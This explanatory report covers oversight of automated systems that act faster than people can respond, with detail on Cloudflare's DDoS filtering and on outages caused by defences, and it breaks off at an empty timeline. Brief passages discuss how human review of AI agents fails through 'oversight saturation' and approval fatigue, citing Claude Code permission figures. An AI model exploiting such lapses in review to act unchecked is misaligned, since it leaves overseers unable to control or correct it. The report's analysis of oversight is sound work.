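# Oversight of automated systems that act faster than people can intervene: market making and network defence

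## Why people cannot approve each action

Some automated systems act, and can do damage, before anyone can notice and respond. The longest-running examples are programs that quote prices in financial markets and systems that filter attack traffic on the internet. In both, people set the rules and read the results, while software takes the individual actions.

### Market making

A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell a security, such as a company's shares. It offers to buy at one price, the bid, and to sell at a higher price, the ask, and earns the difference, called the spread. *The role of designated market makers in the new trading landscape* (Benos and Wetherilt, 2012) describes how market makers do this on a stock exchange by posting limit orders, which are commitments to buy or sell a stated amount at a stated price. The exchange lists these orders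 on a public order book, and anyone can trade against them, best price first. The securities a market maker holds at any moment are its inventory.

Suppose a market maker bids £9.99 and asks £10.01 for 500 shares. If one investor sells it 500 shares and another buys 500, it earns £10 and ends with the same inventory. If only the seller trades and the price then falls to £9.90, it has lost £45. Firms therefore limit how much of each asset they hold. As holdings near a limit, they shift their quoted prices to bring the inventory back, according to *The economics of market-making*, from the Bank for International Settlements.

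The other danger is that quotes go out of date. When news changes what a share is worth, every quote posted before the news is too low or too high, and other traders rush to trade on it. The market maker has to cancel or replace the quote before they do.

### DDoS attacks and mitigation

A distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack floods a network or website with traffic from many machines so that real users cannot reach it. Some attackers send the traffic directly from hijacked devices. Others send small queries to public servers and forge the victim's address as the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Cloudflare (2026), whose network protects more than a fifth of the web, estimates that 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a single server or website, and 100 gigabits per second is enough to knock most unprotected data centres offline.

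Mitigation means detecting attack traffic and dropping, slowing or challenging it. The crudest method is blackholing, in which a network discards everything addressed to the victim. *IXmon* (2020), a study of attacks at internet exchange points, explains that this discards legitimate traffic too, so the victim stays unreachable. A victim can also reroute its traffic through a scrubbing centre, which removes the attack traffic and passes on the rest. Finer filters work from samples of the traffic. Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works* describes how the software looks for a pattern that the attack packets share, writes a temporary rule that blocks or challenges matching packets, and removes the rule when the attack ends. Legitimate traffic that the rule catches by mistake is called a false positive.

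### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation sort systems into three categories by the person's role in their operation. The terms for these categories are common in military work, where Cowen and Williams (2021) compare all three in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. Most financial transactions worked this way until the early 2000s, because people on trading floors handled them. Blackholing on request is an example in network defence, because the internet exchange discards traffic only after the victim asks. *DDoS Never Dies?* (2021), another study of attacks at an internet exchange, found such a request in only 3.82% of the attacks it recorded.

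When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A trader who supervises a quoting program and can cancel its orders is on the loop. So is an engineer who watches a traffic filter and lowers its sensitivity when customers complain that it is blocking them.

A human is out of the loop when the system acts and finishes before any person could step in. Examples include a program that cancels an outdated quote within microseconds and a filter that stops an attack that lasts half a minute.

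The same machine can belong to more than one of these classes, depending on how long the harm takes compared with how long a person takes to respond. With the same filter, people are out of the loop during a half-minute attack but on the loop during a long one, such as the 49.7-hour attack recorded in Cloudflare's report on the third quarter (2026).

### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first sign that a system is going wrong and the point at which serious harm is done. A person can help only if the whole human response fits inside it:

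alert + notice + understand + decide + act < intervention window

Research on partly self-driving cars uses the same comparison. The "takeover time" is how long the driver needs to take control, and the "time budget" is how long the situation allows. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, treats the takeover time as the minimum acceptable time budget. Real cars do not always allow that much time. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles prompted the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane.

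No single experiment times all five steps for a trader or a network engineer, so the estimates below come from several settings.

The first delay is the wait for an alert. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a paper on software for security teams, measured an average of 2.31 seconds from the first suspicious event to the alert. The test system waited for 25 events and received ten a second, so nearly all of the delay was spent gathering enough evidence, and faster computers would not shorten it much. For trading venues, the *General monitoring obligations* of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) allow five seconds for an alert.

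How long a person takes to notice an alert depends on where they are. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times for on-call engineers of five minutes for time-critical services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. A driver already in the seat takes about 2.72 seconds on average to notice a takeover request and take control.

Understanding a situation can take a person seconds or even minutes. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* recounts how viewers of traffic videos needed between 7 and 20 seconds before they could reproduce the layout of the cars, and 20 or more to judge relative speeds. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that industrial plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

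The evidence on how long people take to decide is indirect. Drivers need around 8 seconds to become aware of a developing hazard and around 12 before they feel safe taking over, which suggests that deciding takes about 4 seconds. The figures come from separate experiments, so the difference is only a rough guide.

In total, a person who is at the desk, awake and looking at the right screen needs about 16 to 29 seconds to respond. This estimate is low, because a road is easier to read than an order book. An engineer who has to answer a phone first needs more than five minutes.

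Electronic trading happens much faster. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained nine weeks of message records from the London Stock Exchange for autumn 2015 and identified the races in which some firms tried to take an outdated quote while others tried to cancel it. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, saw 537 races a day. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, less than a millionth of sixteen seconds.

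Prices can also move sharply within milliseconds, in what traders call a mini flash crash. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that in at least 60% of cases the largest part of the price change came from a single order. In those cases, stopping other programs from reacting would do little, because most of the harm comes with the first sign of it. Only a check on the order before it reached the market could have helped.

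Network attacks leave more time than that, but often not enough. Cloudflare has seen record-breaking attacks that lasted 35 seconds, while its filters take up to three seconds on average to respond. Connections and dependent services can then take hours or days to recover. Cloudflare, which sells automatic defences, concludes that there is "no practical window for human intervention", whether an attack lasts half a minute or ten minutes. This conclusion combines two different problems. A half-minute attack is too short for anyone to stop, but a ten-minute attack is too short only for an engineer on call, who might reach a keyboard halfway through. An analyst already watching could act in time.

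### Speed, volume and understanding

Three obstacles stand between a person and useful intervention. They often occur together, but they call for different remedies.

Speed is the obstacle when harm comes before a person can react. Suppose a fault makes a market maker's program offer shares worth £10 for £9. Other programs buy 1,000 of them every hundredth of a second, so the firm loses £100,000 a second. It can survive a loss of £500,000, so the intervention window is five seconds. If an alert supervisor cancels the orders after 16 seconds, the decision is easy and correct, but the firm has already lost £1.6 million, and hiring a second supervisor would not have prevented that.

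People cannot approve every decision when there are too many, even if each could wait. Suppose a hosting company's filter proposes 6,000 blocks a day, each of which can wait ten minutes, and a careful check takes two minutes. The checks would take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. More staff would help, as would grouping the decisions or checking a sample, but these remedies are not enough at the largest scale. Cloudflare's systems dealt with about 8,226 network-layer attacks an hour in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 0.44 seconds. Approving the responses at 30 seconds each would occupy 69 analysts around the clock. This volume, more than the time available for each attack, rules out approval for ten-minute attacks.

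The problem of having too many actions to review has spread with AI agents, systems usually built on a language model that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and in greater number than their reviewers can follow. Reviews still take place, but they can be ineffective for a long time before anything visibly fails.

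Sometimes people have time to intervene but do not know what is wrong. Suppose a quoting program loses £2,000 an hour and its owner can bear to lose £50,000. The team has 25 hours to find the fault. If it could lie in any of 40 components, and each takes an hour and a half to test, a full search takes 60 hours. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of automated diagnosis for cloud computing failures, describes the search for a root cause as slow and prone to error because engineers must piece it together from many kinds of unstructured data. Automation can make the search harder. Bainbridge pointed out that a control system may compensate for a growing fault, so that the readings look normal until the fault can no longer be controlled.

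People can switch off a system without understanding its fault. Bainbridge recommended this where shutting down is simple and cheap, and contrasted such cases with processes that somebody must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. Market making and attack filtering fall between these cases. Turning off a network's filter lets the attack in. A market maker that cancels all its orders still holds its inventory while the price moves, and may breach its obligations to the exchange. In 2012, the London Stock Exchange required designated market makers in its main order-book market to keep a quote up for at least 90% of the day.

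### What a nominal approver adds

There is a good deal of evidence that human approval is often a weak safeguard, even when the person has enough time to intervene.

Bainbridge argues that if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall. If the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the person should overrule it. Experiments on vigilance have also shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source where little happens. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The skills needed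 for taking over also fade from lack of use.

Later research named one part of the problem automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share for very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so these figures do not carry over directly to a trading desk.

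People who must approve requests repeatedly also tend to stop reading what they are agreeing to, a problem that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss as approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the human check with the automatic one, and the testers might have taken more care on projects of their own, but these caveats do less to explain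 the decline within a session.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. People evidently exercise judgement when a question is large enough to be worth thinking about and does not come up every minute. Cowen and Williams go further and prefer "management by consent", in which the operator must agree to each step, because it keeps the operator engaged. They make an exception when almost no time is available, which covers much of what market makers and traffic filters do.

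### Before, during and after

If approving each action is impossible or empty, oversight has to act at some other point.

Before the system runs, people can limit its orders or inventory, test it, and withhold permissions it does not need. A pre-trade control enforces such a limit by automatically blocking any order that breaches it before the order reaches the market. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), in the FCA's handbook, requires investment firms to establish clear methods for developing and testing a trading algorithm before they deploy it or substantially update it. People can also decide at this stage whether to run the system at all. Bainbridge wrote that failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

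While the system runs, automatic stops can intervene faster than a person could. A kill switch cancels a system's open orders or halts its actions at once, and a circuit breaker pauses trading in a security or a whole market when prices move too far. Trading venues must also cap the rate at which members send orders. People still monitor the system for problems that develop slowly. Article 16 of the trading-firm regulation, reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, assigns real-time monitoring to both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not answer to that trader. Automatic stops still depend on choices people made beforehand. A threshold set too low halts a healthy system or blocks real customers, while one set too high does not trigger until after the losses have occurred.

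Oversight after an incident consists of records, review and sanctions. A post-incident review sets out what happened, why, and what will change. Google's engineers write one after every significant incident, with a full timeline and a focus on events rather than blame. Google estimates that an incident takes six hours of work on average, from finding the cause to fixing the bugs. None of this recovers the loss, but people can use it to correct the limits before the next failure, provided the records are detailed enough to show what the machines did. Ordinary order-book data were too coarse for Aquilina and colleagues because such data omit every failed attempt to trade or cancel, and therefore the losers of each race. The researchers needed the exchange's own message logs, timestamped to the microsecond, which they obtained through a formal request under Britain's financial services law.

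## How Cloudflare blocks DDoS attacks without human approval

Cloudflare's engineers used to choose and apply each attack filter by hand. They made mistakes under stress, Majkowski writes in *Meet Gatebot*, and in March 2013 a typo took down the company's whole network. They also had too many settings to keep track of during an attack, so they often applied filters that were broader than necessary and affected legitimate traffic.

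Cloudflare then built Gatebot, a program that sampled traffic from across the network, identified the target of an attack and sent filters to the servers. Some versions could still prompt an engineer for confirmation before acting. Gatebot activated one set of its filters between 30 and 1,500 times a day.

Gatebot worked from the centre of the network, which suited large attacks that hit many data centres at once but not small local ones. In mid-2019 Cloudflare added dosd ("denial of service daemon"), a program that runs on every server in every data centre and can block an attack without waiting for a central decision. Yoachimik reported in *A deep-dive into Cloudflare’s autonomous edge DDoS protection* that, in early results, dosd detected 98.6% of network-layer attacks, which flood a connection with packets, and stopped 81% of HTTP attacks, which flood a website with page requests. A central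 version of dosd still handles attacks spread across the world, as Cloudflare's *Main components* explains.

### The attack of May 2025

In mid-May 2025, attackers sent 37.4 terabytes of data in 45 seconds to a single internet address belonging to a hosting company that was a Cloudflare customer. The attack peaked at 7.3 terabits per second, a record at the time. Yoachimik's *Defending the Internet* reports more than 122,000 source addresses in 161 countries. Nearly all of the traffic was UDP, a protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection.

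The first defence was the layout of the network. Cloudflare uses anycast, in which many data centres announce the same internet address and each packet travels to the nearest one. In *How Cloudflare auto-mitigated world record 3.8 Tbps DDoS attack*, Arora, Bohrer and colleagues explain that packets from a hijacked video recorder in Dallas would go to a server in Dallas, and those from a webcam in London to a server in London. In the May attack, 477 data centres shared the load, an average of about 15 gigabits per second each at the peak, though the load was uneven because almost half of the traffic came from Brazil and Vietnam. Cloudflare also has plenty of spare capacity for incoming data, because its links are equally large in both directions and websites send out far more than they receive.

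Anycast does not remove any attack traffic, but it keeps the links from filling up while the software works out what to block.

Inside each data centre, a load balancer assigned the packets to servers. Each server copied a sample of them in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, as they arrived from the network card. The copies went to dosd for analysis. Because dosd works on copies, it does not delay the traffic.

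The program then compared the packets' headers, the part of each packet that records its source, destination and protocol, and looked for values that many suspicious packets shared. A header field is useful only if the attack packets have the same value in it, so Cloudflare leaves the source address out of the pattern when an attack comes from many addresses. The May attack also hit an average of 21,925 ports (numbered channels at the target address) and came from a similar spread of source ports, so port numbers would have been little use as well. Yoachimik does not reveal which fields dosd used.

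dosd used the shared values to generate candidate fingerprints, each a different combination of fields. It then ranked the candidates by how many sampled packets each one matched. Nothing happens to the traffic until a count passes an activation threshold, which is meant to prevent false positives.

Once the count passed the threshold, dosd compiled the fingerprint into a small program that the kernel could run directly. The program checked every arriving packet, not just the sample, and dropped those that matched before they used much of the server's processing power. The servers also sent their leading fingerprints to one another, within each data centre and around the world, so a server could have the right rule before much of the attack reached it. After the attack, the rule timed out and the system removed it.

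Yoachimik does not say how soon Cloudflare dropped the first packets. Cloudflare's general figure is up to three seconds on average. At three seconds, about 2.5 terabytes, or 7% of the attack, would have arrived before the filter took effect. No person approved the response, and the attack triggered no alert.

### Choosing a fingerprint

An invented example shows why the choice of fingerprint matters. Suppose 200 people are playing an online game, and each sends the server 50 packets a second, so together they send 10,000. Attackers then add 90,000 packets a second. The server can handle 30,000 a second.

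All the packets, real and hostile, use UDP and go to the same port. However, 90% of the attack packets also share one source port, which only four of the players happen to use. Three possible fingerprints would have these effects:

| Fingerprint | Attack packets dropped per second | Players blocked | Packets still reaching the server per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: UDP to the game's port | 90,000 (100%) | 200 | 0 |
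| Narrow: the same, from the shared source port | 81,000 (90%) | 4 | 18,800 |
| Very narrow: the same, from a single source address | 900 (1%) | 0 | 99,100 |

The broad fingerprint stops the whole attack, but nobody can play, which is what the attackers wanted. The very narrow one blocks no players but leaves the server overwhelmed. The narrow fingerprint lets through 9,000 attack packets a second, which the server can handle, and 196 people keep playing. The other four are cut off until the rule expires.

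The table shows how many of the matching packets came from real players, but dosd can count matches without being able to identify which are legitimate. On matches alone, it would choose the broad fingerprint, which matches 100,000 packets a second against 81,200 for the narrow one. It would always choose the broader one, because a broad fingerprint matches everything that a narrower version of it matches, so the count cannot be the only criterion. Cloudflare says the aim is to match the attack closely without affecting legitimate traffic, but does not say how dosd balances the two.

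Comparing each count with normal traffic would help. Before the attack, the broad pattern matched 10,000 packets a second and the narrow one matched 200. The attack multiplied the broad pattern's count by ten and the narrow pattern's by about 400.

The example also shows why Cloudflare sets its thresholds per fingerprint. Suppose the threshold is 20,000 matches a second, and a new version of the game attracts 1,000 players, who together send 50,000 packets a second. The broad fingerprint would pass the threshold and lock all of them out, although there is no attack. The narrow one would match only about 1,000 packets a second, so it would stay inactive.

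### Who sets the limits, and when

People make most of the decisions about blocking before an attack begins. Cloudflare's engineers write the detection rules and give each one a threshold, a sensitivity level and a default action. The thresholds differ between rules, and between single data centres and the network as a whole. Cloudflare does not publish most of them because, it says, customers could not easily tell which ones would apply to their traffic. Cloudflare's *Adaptive DDoS Protection* does give the threshold for attacks that cause a customer's own web server to fail. The rule takes effect above 1,000 errors a second. For paying customers, the error rate must also be at least five times the normal level of traffic.

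The default action depends on how confident the engineers are that a rule identifies attacks. According to Cloudflare's *Override examples*, high-confidence rules block traffic, while low-confidence rules use something milder, such as a challenge, a test that the visitor's browser has to pass. A mistaken challenge does less harm than a mistaken block because a real visitor can pass the test and carry on. Only browsers can take the test, so for mobile apps and games Cloudflare advises customers to block suspicious traffic instead. If a milder action lets part of an attack through, the customer can switch the rule to blocking.

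New rules start in log-only mode, which records the traffic a rule would have acted on but lets it pass. Under the procedure in Cloudflare's *Changelog*, staff announce the new rule as a scheduled change, customers can see what it matches and lower its sensitivity if it looks wrong, and staff later switch it to its intended action. In September 2022, for instance, Cloudflare switched one rule from logging traffic to challenging it. The rule concerned user agents, the labels browsers and other programs use to identify themselves. Cloudflare also makes emergency releases, but only for new, high-priority threats where a false positive is unlikely.

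Under this procedure, staff approve a rule once, after a trial on real traffic, and the rule can then block any number of attacks without further approval.

Large customers can run a similar trial of their own. Cloudflare advises those on its Enterprise plan to set all the rules to log-only before they move their traffic to its network. They then adjust any rules that would have blocked real users and turn the default actions back on. Customers on cheaper plans cannot use log-only mode, so the rules act on their traffic from the first day. They also don't get a service that looks for false positives caused by new rules. A small business that depends on an unusual app therefore has less protection from mistakes than a large company with the same app.

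All customers can change a rule's sensitivity at any time. The default is high, and the other settings are medium, low and "essentially off". A change takes effect within one or two minutes, which is too slow to help during a 45-second attack but fast enough to help when a rule keeps blocking a customer's app for hours.

Customers can also weaken their protection by accident. Those who pay for the advanced service can block attacks at low sensitivity while logging at high sensitivity, to see what a stricter setting would catch. They have to enter the blocking instruction first, because otherwise the logging instruction matches everything and the system blocks nothing.

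The last safeguard is that the rules dosd creates expire once traffic stops matching them. By contrast, somebody has to remember to remove a filter made by hand, and a forgotten one can block legitimate traffic long after the attack. Expiry doesn't help if a rule wrongly matches an app that sends data all day, because the app's traffic keeps the rule active. The block then lasts until somebody notices it and changes the setting.

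### Rules of thumb and machine learning

Yoachimik calls dosd a "heuristic engine", and Arora and colleagues write that it relies on "curated heuristics", which are rules of thumb that people write and revise. The fingerprints are new each time, but dosd finds them by a procedure its engineers set. Neither account describes it as a model trained on past attacks, although Yoachimik mentions proprietary techniques that he does not explain. Written rules let a customer who finds a mistaken block look up the name of the rule responsible and turn down only that rule.

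Cloudflare does use machine learning in Adaptive DDoS Protection, a separate set of rules for large customers. These rules compare current traffic with a profile of the customer's normal traffic. The profile is a simple statistic. Each day the system takes the highest traffic rates from the past seven days, discards the top 5% as outliers, and stores the result for each country, protocol or other category. Yoachimik's *Introducing Cloudflare Adaptive DDoS Protection* gives the example of a website that normally receives up to 2,000 requests a second from Germany, 3,000 from France and 10,000 from Brazil.

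Traffic far above the profile could be an attack or a crowd of real customers. A shop's annual sale would look abnormal, because a seven-day profile contains no record of last year's sale. To help distinguish attacks from real customers, a machine learning model scores how likely the traffic is to come from automated programs rather than people, and the rules take that score into account.

Most of the adaptive rules only log traffic until the customer lets them act. The user-agent rule is an exception and has challenged traffic by default since 2022. Cloudflare therefore generally gives more freedom to its written rules, which block from the start, than to the rules that use a trained model.

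### Whether a person could keep up

Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, about three times the 5.9 million that *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco) recorded a year earlier. Most were small, with 98% below one gigabit per second. Only 251 exceeded one terabit per second, down from 805 in the previous quarter, possibly because police had dismantled four of the largest networks of hijacked devices earlier in the year.

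The largest attacks can be very short. Cloudflare's *Navigating 2026’s cybersecurity landscape* lists a November 2025 attack among 2025's records. It reached 31.4 terabits per second, more than four times the peak of the May attack, and lasted 35 seconds, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* (2026).

Cloudflare says that most attacks "end long before a human analyst could see the alert". Its evidence is that 96% of attacks in the third quarter of 2026 ended in less than ten minutes. A year earlier the figure was 89%, and Yoachimik and Pacheco said attacks that short were too fast for any human to react to.

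The company's figure does not establish this, because it combines attacks that last nine seconds with attacks that last nine minutes, and an analyst who is already watching could respond to the longer ones. Testing the claim would require knowing how many attacks end within half a minute, too soon for that analyst to act, and how many end within five minutes, too soon for an on-call engineer to act. The quarterly report does not include either number.

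Whether a person can act in time also depends on what they are supposed to achieve. A small website may go down in the first seconds of an attack, too soon for anyone to prevent the outage. But if the attack lasts nine minutes and an analyst stops it after one, the site may avoid most of the downtime.

The claim holds for the record-breaking attacks. Even an analyst who was watching the May 2025 attack and took half a minute to decide would have had only 15 seconds left to put a filter in place. A customer's change of settings takes at least a minute to take effect.

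The number of attacks is a better argument against individual approval than their short duration. At one attack every 0.44 seconds, there would be too many responses for people to approve even if each attack lasted an hour. That rate depends somewhat on what Cloudflare counts as one attack. It recorded an 18-day campaign in early 2025 as 13.5 million attacks, or 750,000 a day, and a person could in principle have approved a single response to the whole campaign. However, the campaign used several methods against both Cloudflare and its customers, so a single approval would have been general permission to filter, with no check on any particular filter.

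People could review the longer attacks while they are under way. The 4% that lasted ten minutes or more come to about 330 an hour, so three analysts dividing them up could spend 30 seconds on each. They could not approve the filters beforehand, because nobody can tell in the first second how long an attack will last, but they could check whether a filter that is still running is blocking the right traffic.

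Cloudflare staff discovered the 2025 campaign only while preparing a quarterly report. The company offers this as an example of how effective its defences are, and it is reasonable evidence that the attacks caused no serious disruption. It also means that for 18 days the filters acted millions of times without anyone at the company noticing the pattern. If some of the filters had been blocking real users, Cloudflare would have depended on its customers to report it.

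### False positives

Cloudflare publishes the number of attacks it blocks in its threat reports, but it gives no false-positive rate there, in its engineering posts or in its manual. It does acknowledge that old applications, faulty programs and services that depart from the usual protocols can produce traffic that looks like an attack, and its manual warns that blocking this traffic can cause "service disruptions and outages". Yoachimik adds that aggressive filtering of UDP can interrupt voice calls, video conferences and online games.

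Even a very low error rate could matter at this scale. If one response in 10,000 blocked real users, there would have been 1,820 such mistakes in the third quarter of 2026, or about 20 a day. That rate is hypothetical, and the true one could be much lower or much higher.

Measuring it would be difficult. When a filter drops a packet, the system doesn't establish whether the sender was a real user. The four players in the example would notice only a lost connection, and might well blame the game. Unless somebody reports the mistake, the system can't distinguish it from a successful block, so false positives may even increase the number of attacks that Cloudflare reports. Log-only mode allows a fairer test, because the traffic gets through and the customer can check whether it was harmless. Only the customers and Cloudflare see the results of those checks.

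Filters also make the opposite mistake and miss attacks that are too small to reach a threshold or that match no rule.

All the evidence on how well dosd works comes from Cloudflare, which built it and sells protection based on it. This includes the statement that the May 2025 attack was blocked "without causing any incidents". Cloudflare is well placed to measure the size and duration of attacks, but its claim that dosd is accurate is harder to accept without outside evidence. An independent test would send a known mixture of attack and legitimate traffic through the filters and measure how much attack traffic got through and how much legitimate traffic was blocked.

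## When DDoS defences caused the outage

A faulty defence can do far more harm than a false positive if it disables the routers that carry everyone's traffic. This happened at Cloudflare in 2013 and at CenturyLink, one of the world's largest internet carriers, in 2020. In Microsoft's 2024 outage, the defence stopped the attack, but problems began an hour later, while the defence was switching off.

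### BGP and Flowspec

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Two routers open a connection, called a BGP session, exchange lists of routes, and then send updates whenever a route changes. If the session breaks, each router normally discards the routes it received from the other. Large networks also use BGP internally to share routes among their own routers.

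Flowspec extends BGP so that its updates can carry filter rules. A rule consists of conditions, such as a destination address or a packet length, and an action, such as dropping matching packets. An engineer enters a rule once, and routers across the whole network apply it almost instantly. In *August 30th 2020* (2020), Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, calls this useful for responding to an attack but dangerous if somebody makes a mistake. The rules depend on the same BGP sessions as the routes, so a rule that blocks BGP also blocks the usual way to withdraw it.

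### Cloudflare, 3 March 2013

Cloudflare had 23 data centres in 14 countries at the time and used Flowspec to send filters to their routers. On the morning of 3 March, somebody attacked a customer's DNS servers, which translate website names into internet addresses.

According to Prince's *Today's Outage Post Mortem*, written the same day, an internal program analysed the attack and automatically produced a description of its packets, giving their length as between 99,971 and 99,985 bytes. Most internet packets are no longer than about 1,500 bytes, and Cloudflare had set a maximum of 4,470 on its own network. A member of the operations team nevertheless used the figures to write a rule that dropped packets of that length, and sent it to the routers. Adding rules from the program's output was normal practice.

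No packet was that long, so the rule should have had no effect. Instead, the routers that processed it used up all their memory and crashed. At 09:47 UTC Cloudflare's network and its customers' websites went offline.

Cloudflare had a program that rebooted crashed routers automatically, but it worked in only a few cases. Anycast, which normally spreads an attack over many data centres, then sent the whole network's ordinary traffic to the few that had come back, and they failed again.

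Staff could not reach the management ports of many of the other routers, but they got into some, saw that the rule was causing the crashes, and removed it. They then telephoned the data centres and asked people there to restart the remaining routers by hand. Services began to return after about 30 minutes, and all were back by 10:49, 62 minutes after the failure.

Majkowski later attributed the outage to a typo, but Prince's account does not mention one. Prince says the employee entered the program's figures exactly as given, and the figures were wrong.

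A careful reader could have noticed the error, since the stated length was more than 22 times the network's maximum, but it would have suggested only that the rule was useless. An engineer in the middle of an attack has little reason to hold back a rule that seems harmless, and nothing in the wording showed that the router software would crash. A trial on one router could have revealed the problem. In AusNOG's *Cloudflare offline* (2013), a discussion among Australian network operators, one operator said the bug looked easy to reproduce.

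The human approval therefore added almost no protection. People can also make the mistake themselves. Prince's *Post Mortem* describes another Cloudflare outage, in which staff who had been fighting an attack all night misapplied a traffic limit while a network provider was also having problems.

After the 2013 failure, Prince promised more testing of Flowspec filters and said Cloudflare would look for ways to apply each rule only in the data centres that needed it. By 2020 the company had stopped using Flowspec.

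### CenturyLink, 30 August 2020

A CenturyLink customer asked the company to block traffic from a single internet address. CenturyLink told its customers that it had entered the rule with wildcards, which match any value, instead of limiting it to that address (Medina and Kesavan, 2020, *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis*). Filters that might have contained the mistake also failed.

The resulting rule stopped routers across the network from establishing BGP sessions. CenturyLink did not publish the rule's wording, but Prince shows that a simple rule could have this effect. BGP sessions use TCP, a common connection protocol, on port 179, so a rule that drops all TCP packets addressed to that port would block every session.

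Prince suggests that the routers then got caught in a loop, and Medina and Kesavan describe the same one:

1. A router opens a BGP session and works through the list of updates it receives.
2. It reaches the faulty rule and applies it.
3. The rule blocks BGP packets, so the session breaks.
4. The router discards the rule, because it came through that session.
5. BGP packets can pass again, so the router opens a new session and receives the rule again.

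Measurements from outside the network support this explanation. The volume of BGP updates across the internet, usually 1.5 to 2 megabytes every 15 minutes, rose to more than 26 megabytes and stayed high throughout the outage. If the rule had blocked BGP only once, updates should have surged and then returned to normal. Medina and Kesavan, of the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, also saw CenturyLink's routes change in rapid bursts at regular intervals.

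The timeline below combines their observations and Prince's with measurements from Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* (2020).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | Cloudflare sees a jump in connection errors, and its systems start rerouting traffic within seconds |
| 10:11 | CenturyLink's main network announces 1,691 routes, down from 13,478 at 09:56. Cloudflare's systems have stopped using CenturyLink in all 48 cities where the two networks connect |
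| 12:33 | CenturyLink acknowledges the outage on Twitter |
| 13:00 | NTT, another large carrier, starts to route around CenturyLink |
| About 14:00 | CenturyLink asks the carrier Telia to disconnect from it |
| About 14:30 | CenturyLink resolves the fault, according to Prince |
| About 15:30 | The outage is fully over, according to Medina and Kesavan |

Cloudflare measured a 3.5% drop in global traffic. Nearly all of the drop was in the United States, where CenturyLink's internet subscribers were almost completely offline.

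Other companies had limited ways to protect themselves. A network whose carrier fails normally withdraws its routes from that carrier, and traffic then takes another path. CenturyLink's routers kept announcing routes that customers had already withdrawn, so traffic continued to flow into the broken network. The restaurant booking service OpenTable lost traffic throughout the outage. GoToMeeting, a video conferencing service, switched to a backup carrier and stayed mostly reachable, partly because other networks happened to prefer the backup's routes.

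Cloudflare's automatic rerouting immediately halved its connection errors and soon cut them to about a quarter of their peak. Its engineers reduced them by another 5% by hand. The remaining errors lasted until CenturyLink repaired its network, because some websites had no other connection to the internet.

According to a company statement that Qrator quotes, CenturyLink fixed the problem by changing the configuration across its whole network to block the faulty rule. The reason this took more than four hours is less certain. Prince guesses that each turn of the loop lengthened the queue of updates until the routers ran short of memory and processing power, which made it hard for staff to log in. The request to Telia fits this guess, because a router with fewer neighbours has fewer updates to process. The time of day may also have slowed the repair, since it was about four on a Sunday morning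 at the network's base in Denver.

### Microsoft Azure, 30 July 2024

Automatic mitigation was routine at Microsoft by 2024. Microsoft (2026) reports that network-layer attacks had reached about 4,500 a day by June 2024. The attack of 30 July hit Azure Front Door, a service that delivers websites and applications from nearly 200 locations. It was a SYN flood, which overwhelms its target with requests to open connections.

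The attack lasted from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC. Microsoft said in its preliminary review, which the software company Workspot reproduced in *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024), that the defences stopped the attack automatically with minimal effect on customers. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Disruption Analysis* (2024) recorded some degradation between 10:30 and 11:00, but the main disruption began at 11:45, an hour after the attack ended.

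At that point, the protection service was returning traffic to its normal routes. One site in Europe could not update its routes because a local power outage had disrupted the control plane, the system that sends routing instructions to network equipment. European traffic therefore continued to pass through the DDoS protection system. This alone would have done no harm, but an older, unnoticed configuration fault in Microsoft's network also sent traffic from outside Europe to the same system. The combined traffic caused congestion, and customers in several regions experienced delays and failed connections.

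*Post Incident Review (PIR)*, a timeline apparently copied from Microsoft's final review, shows how the company responded.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
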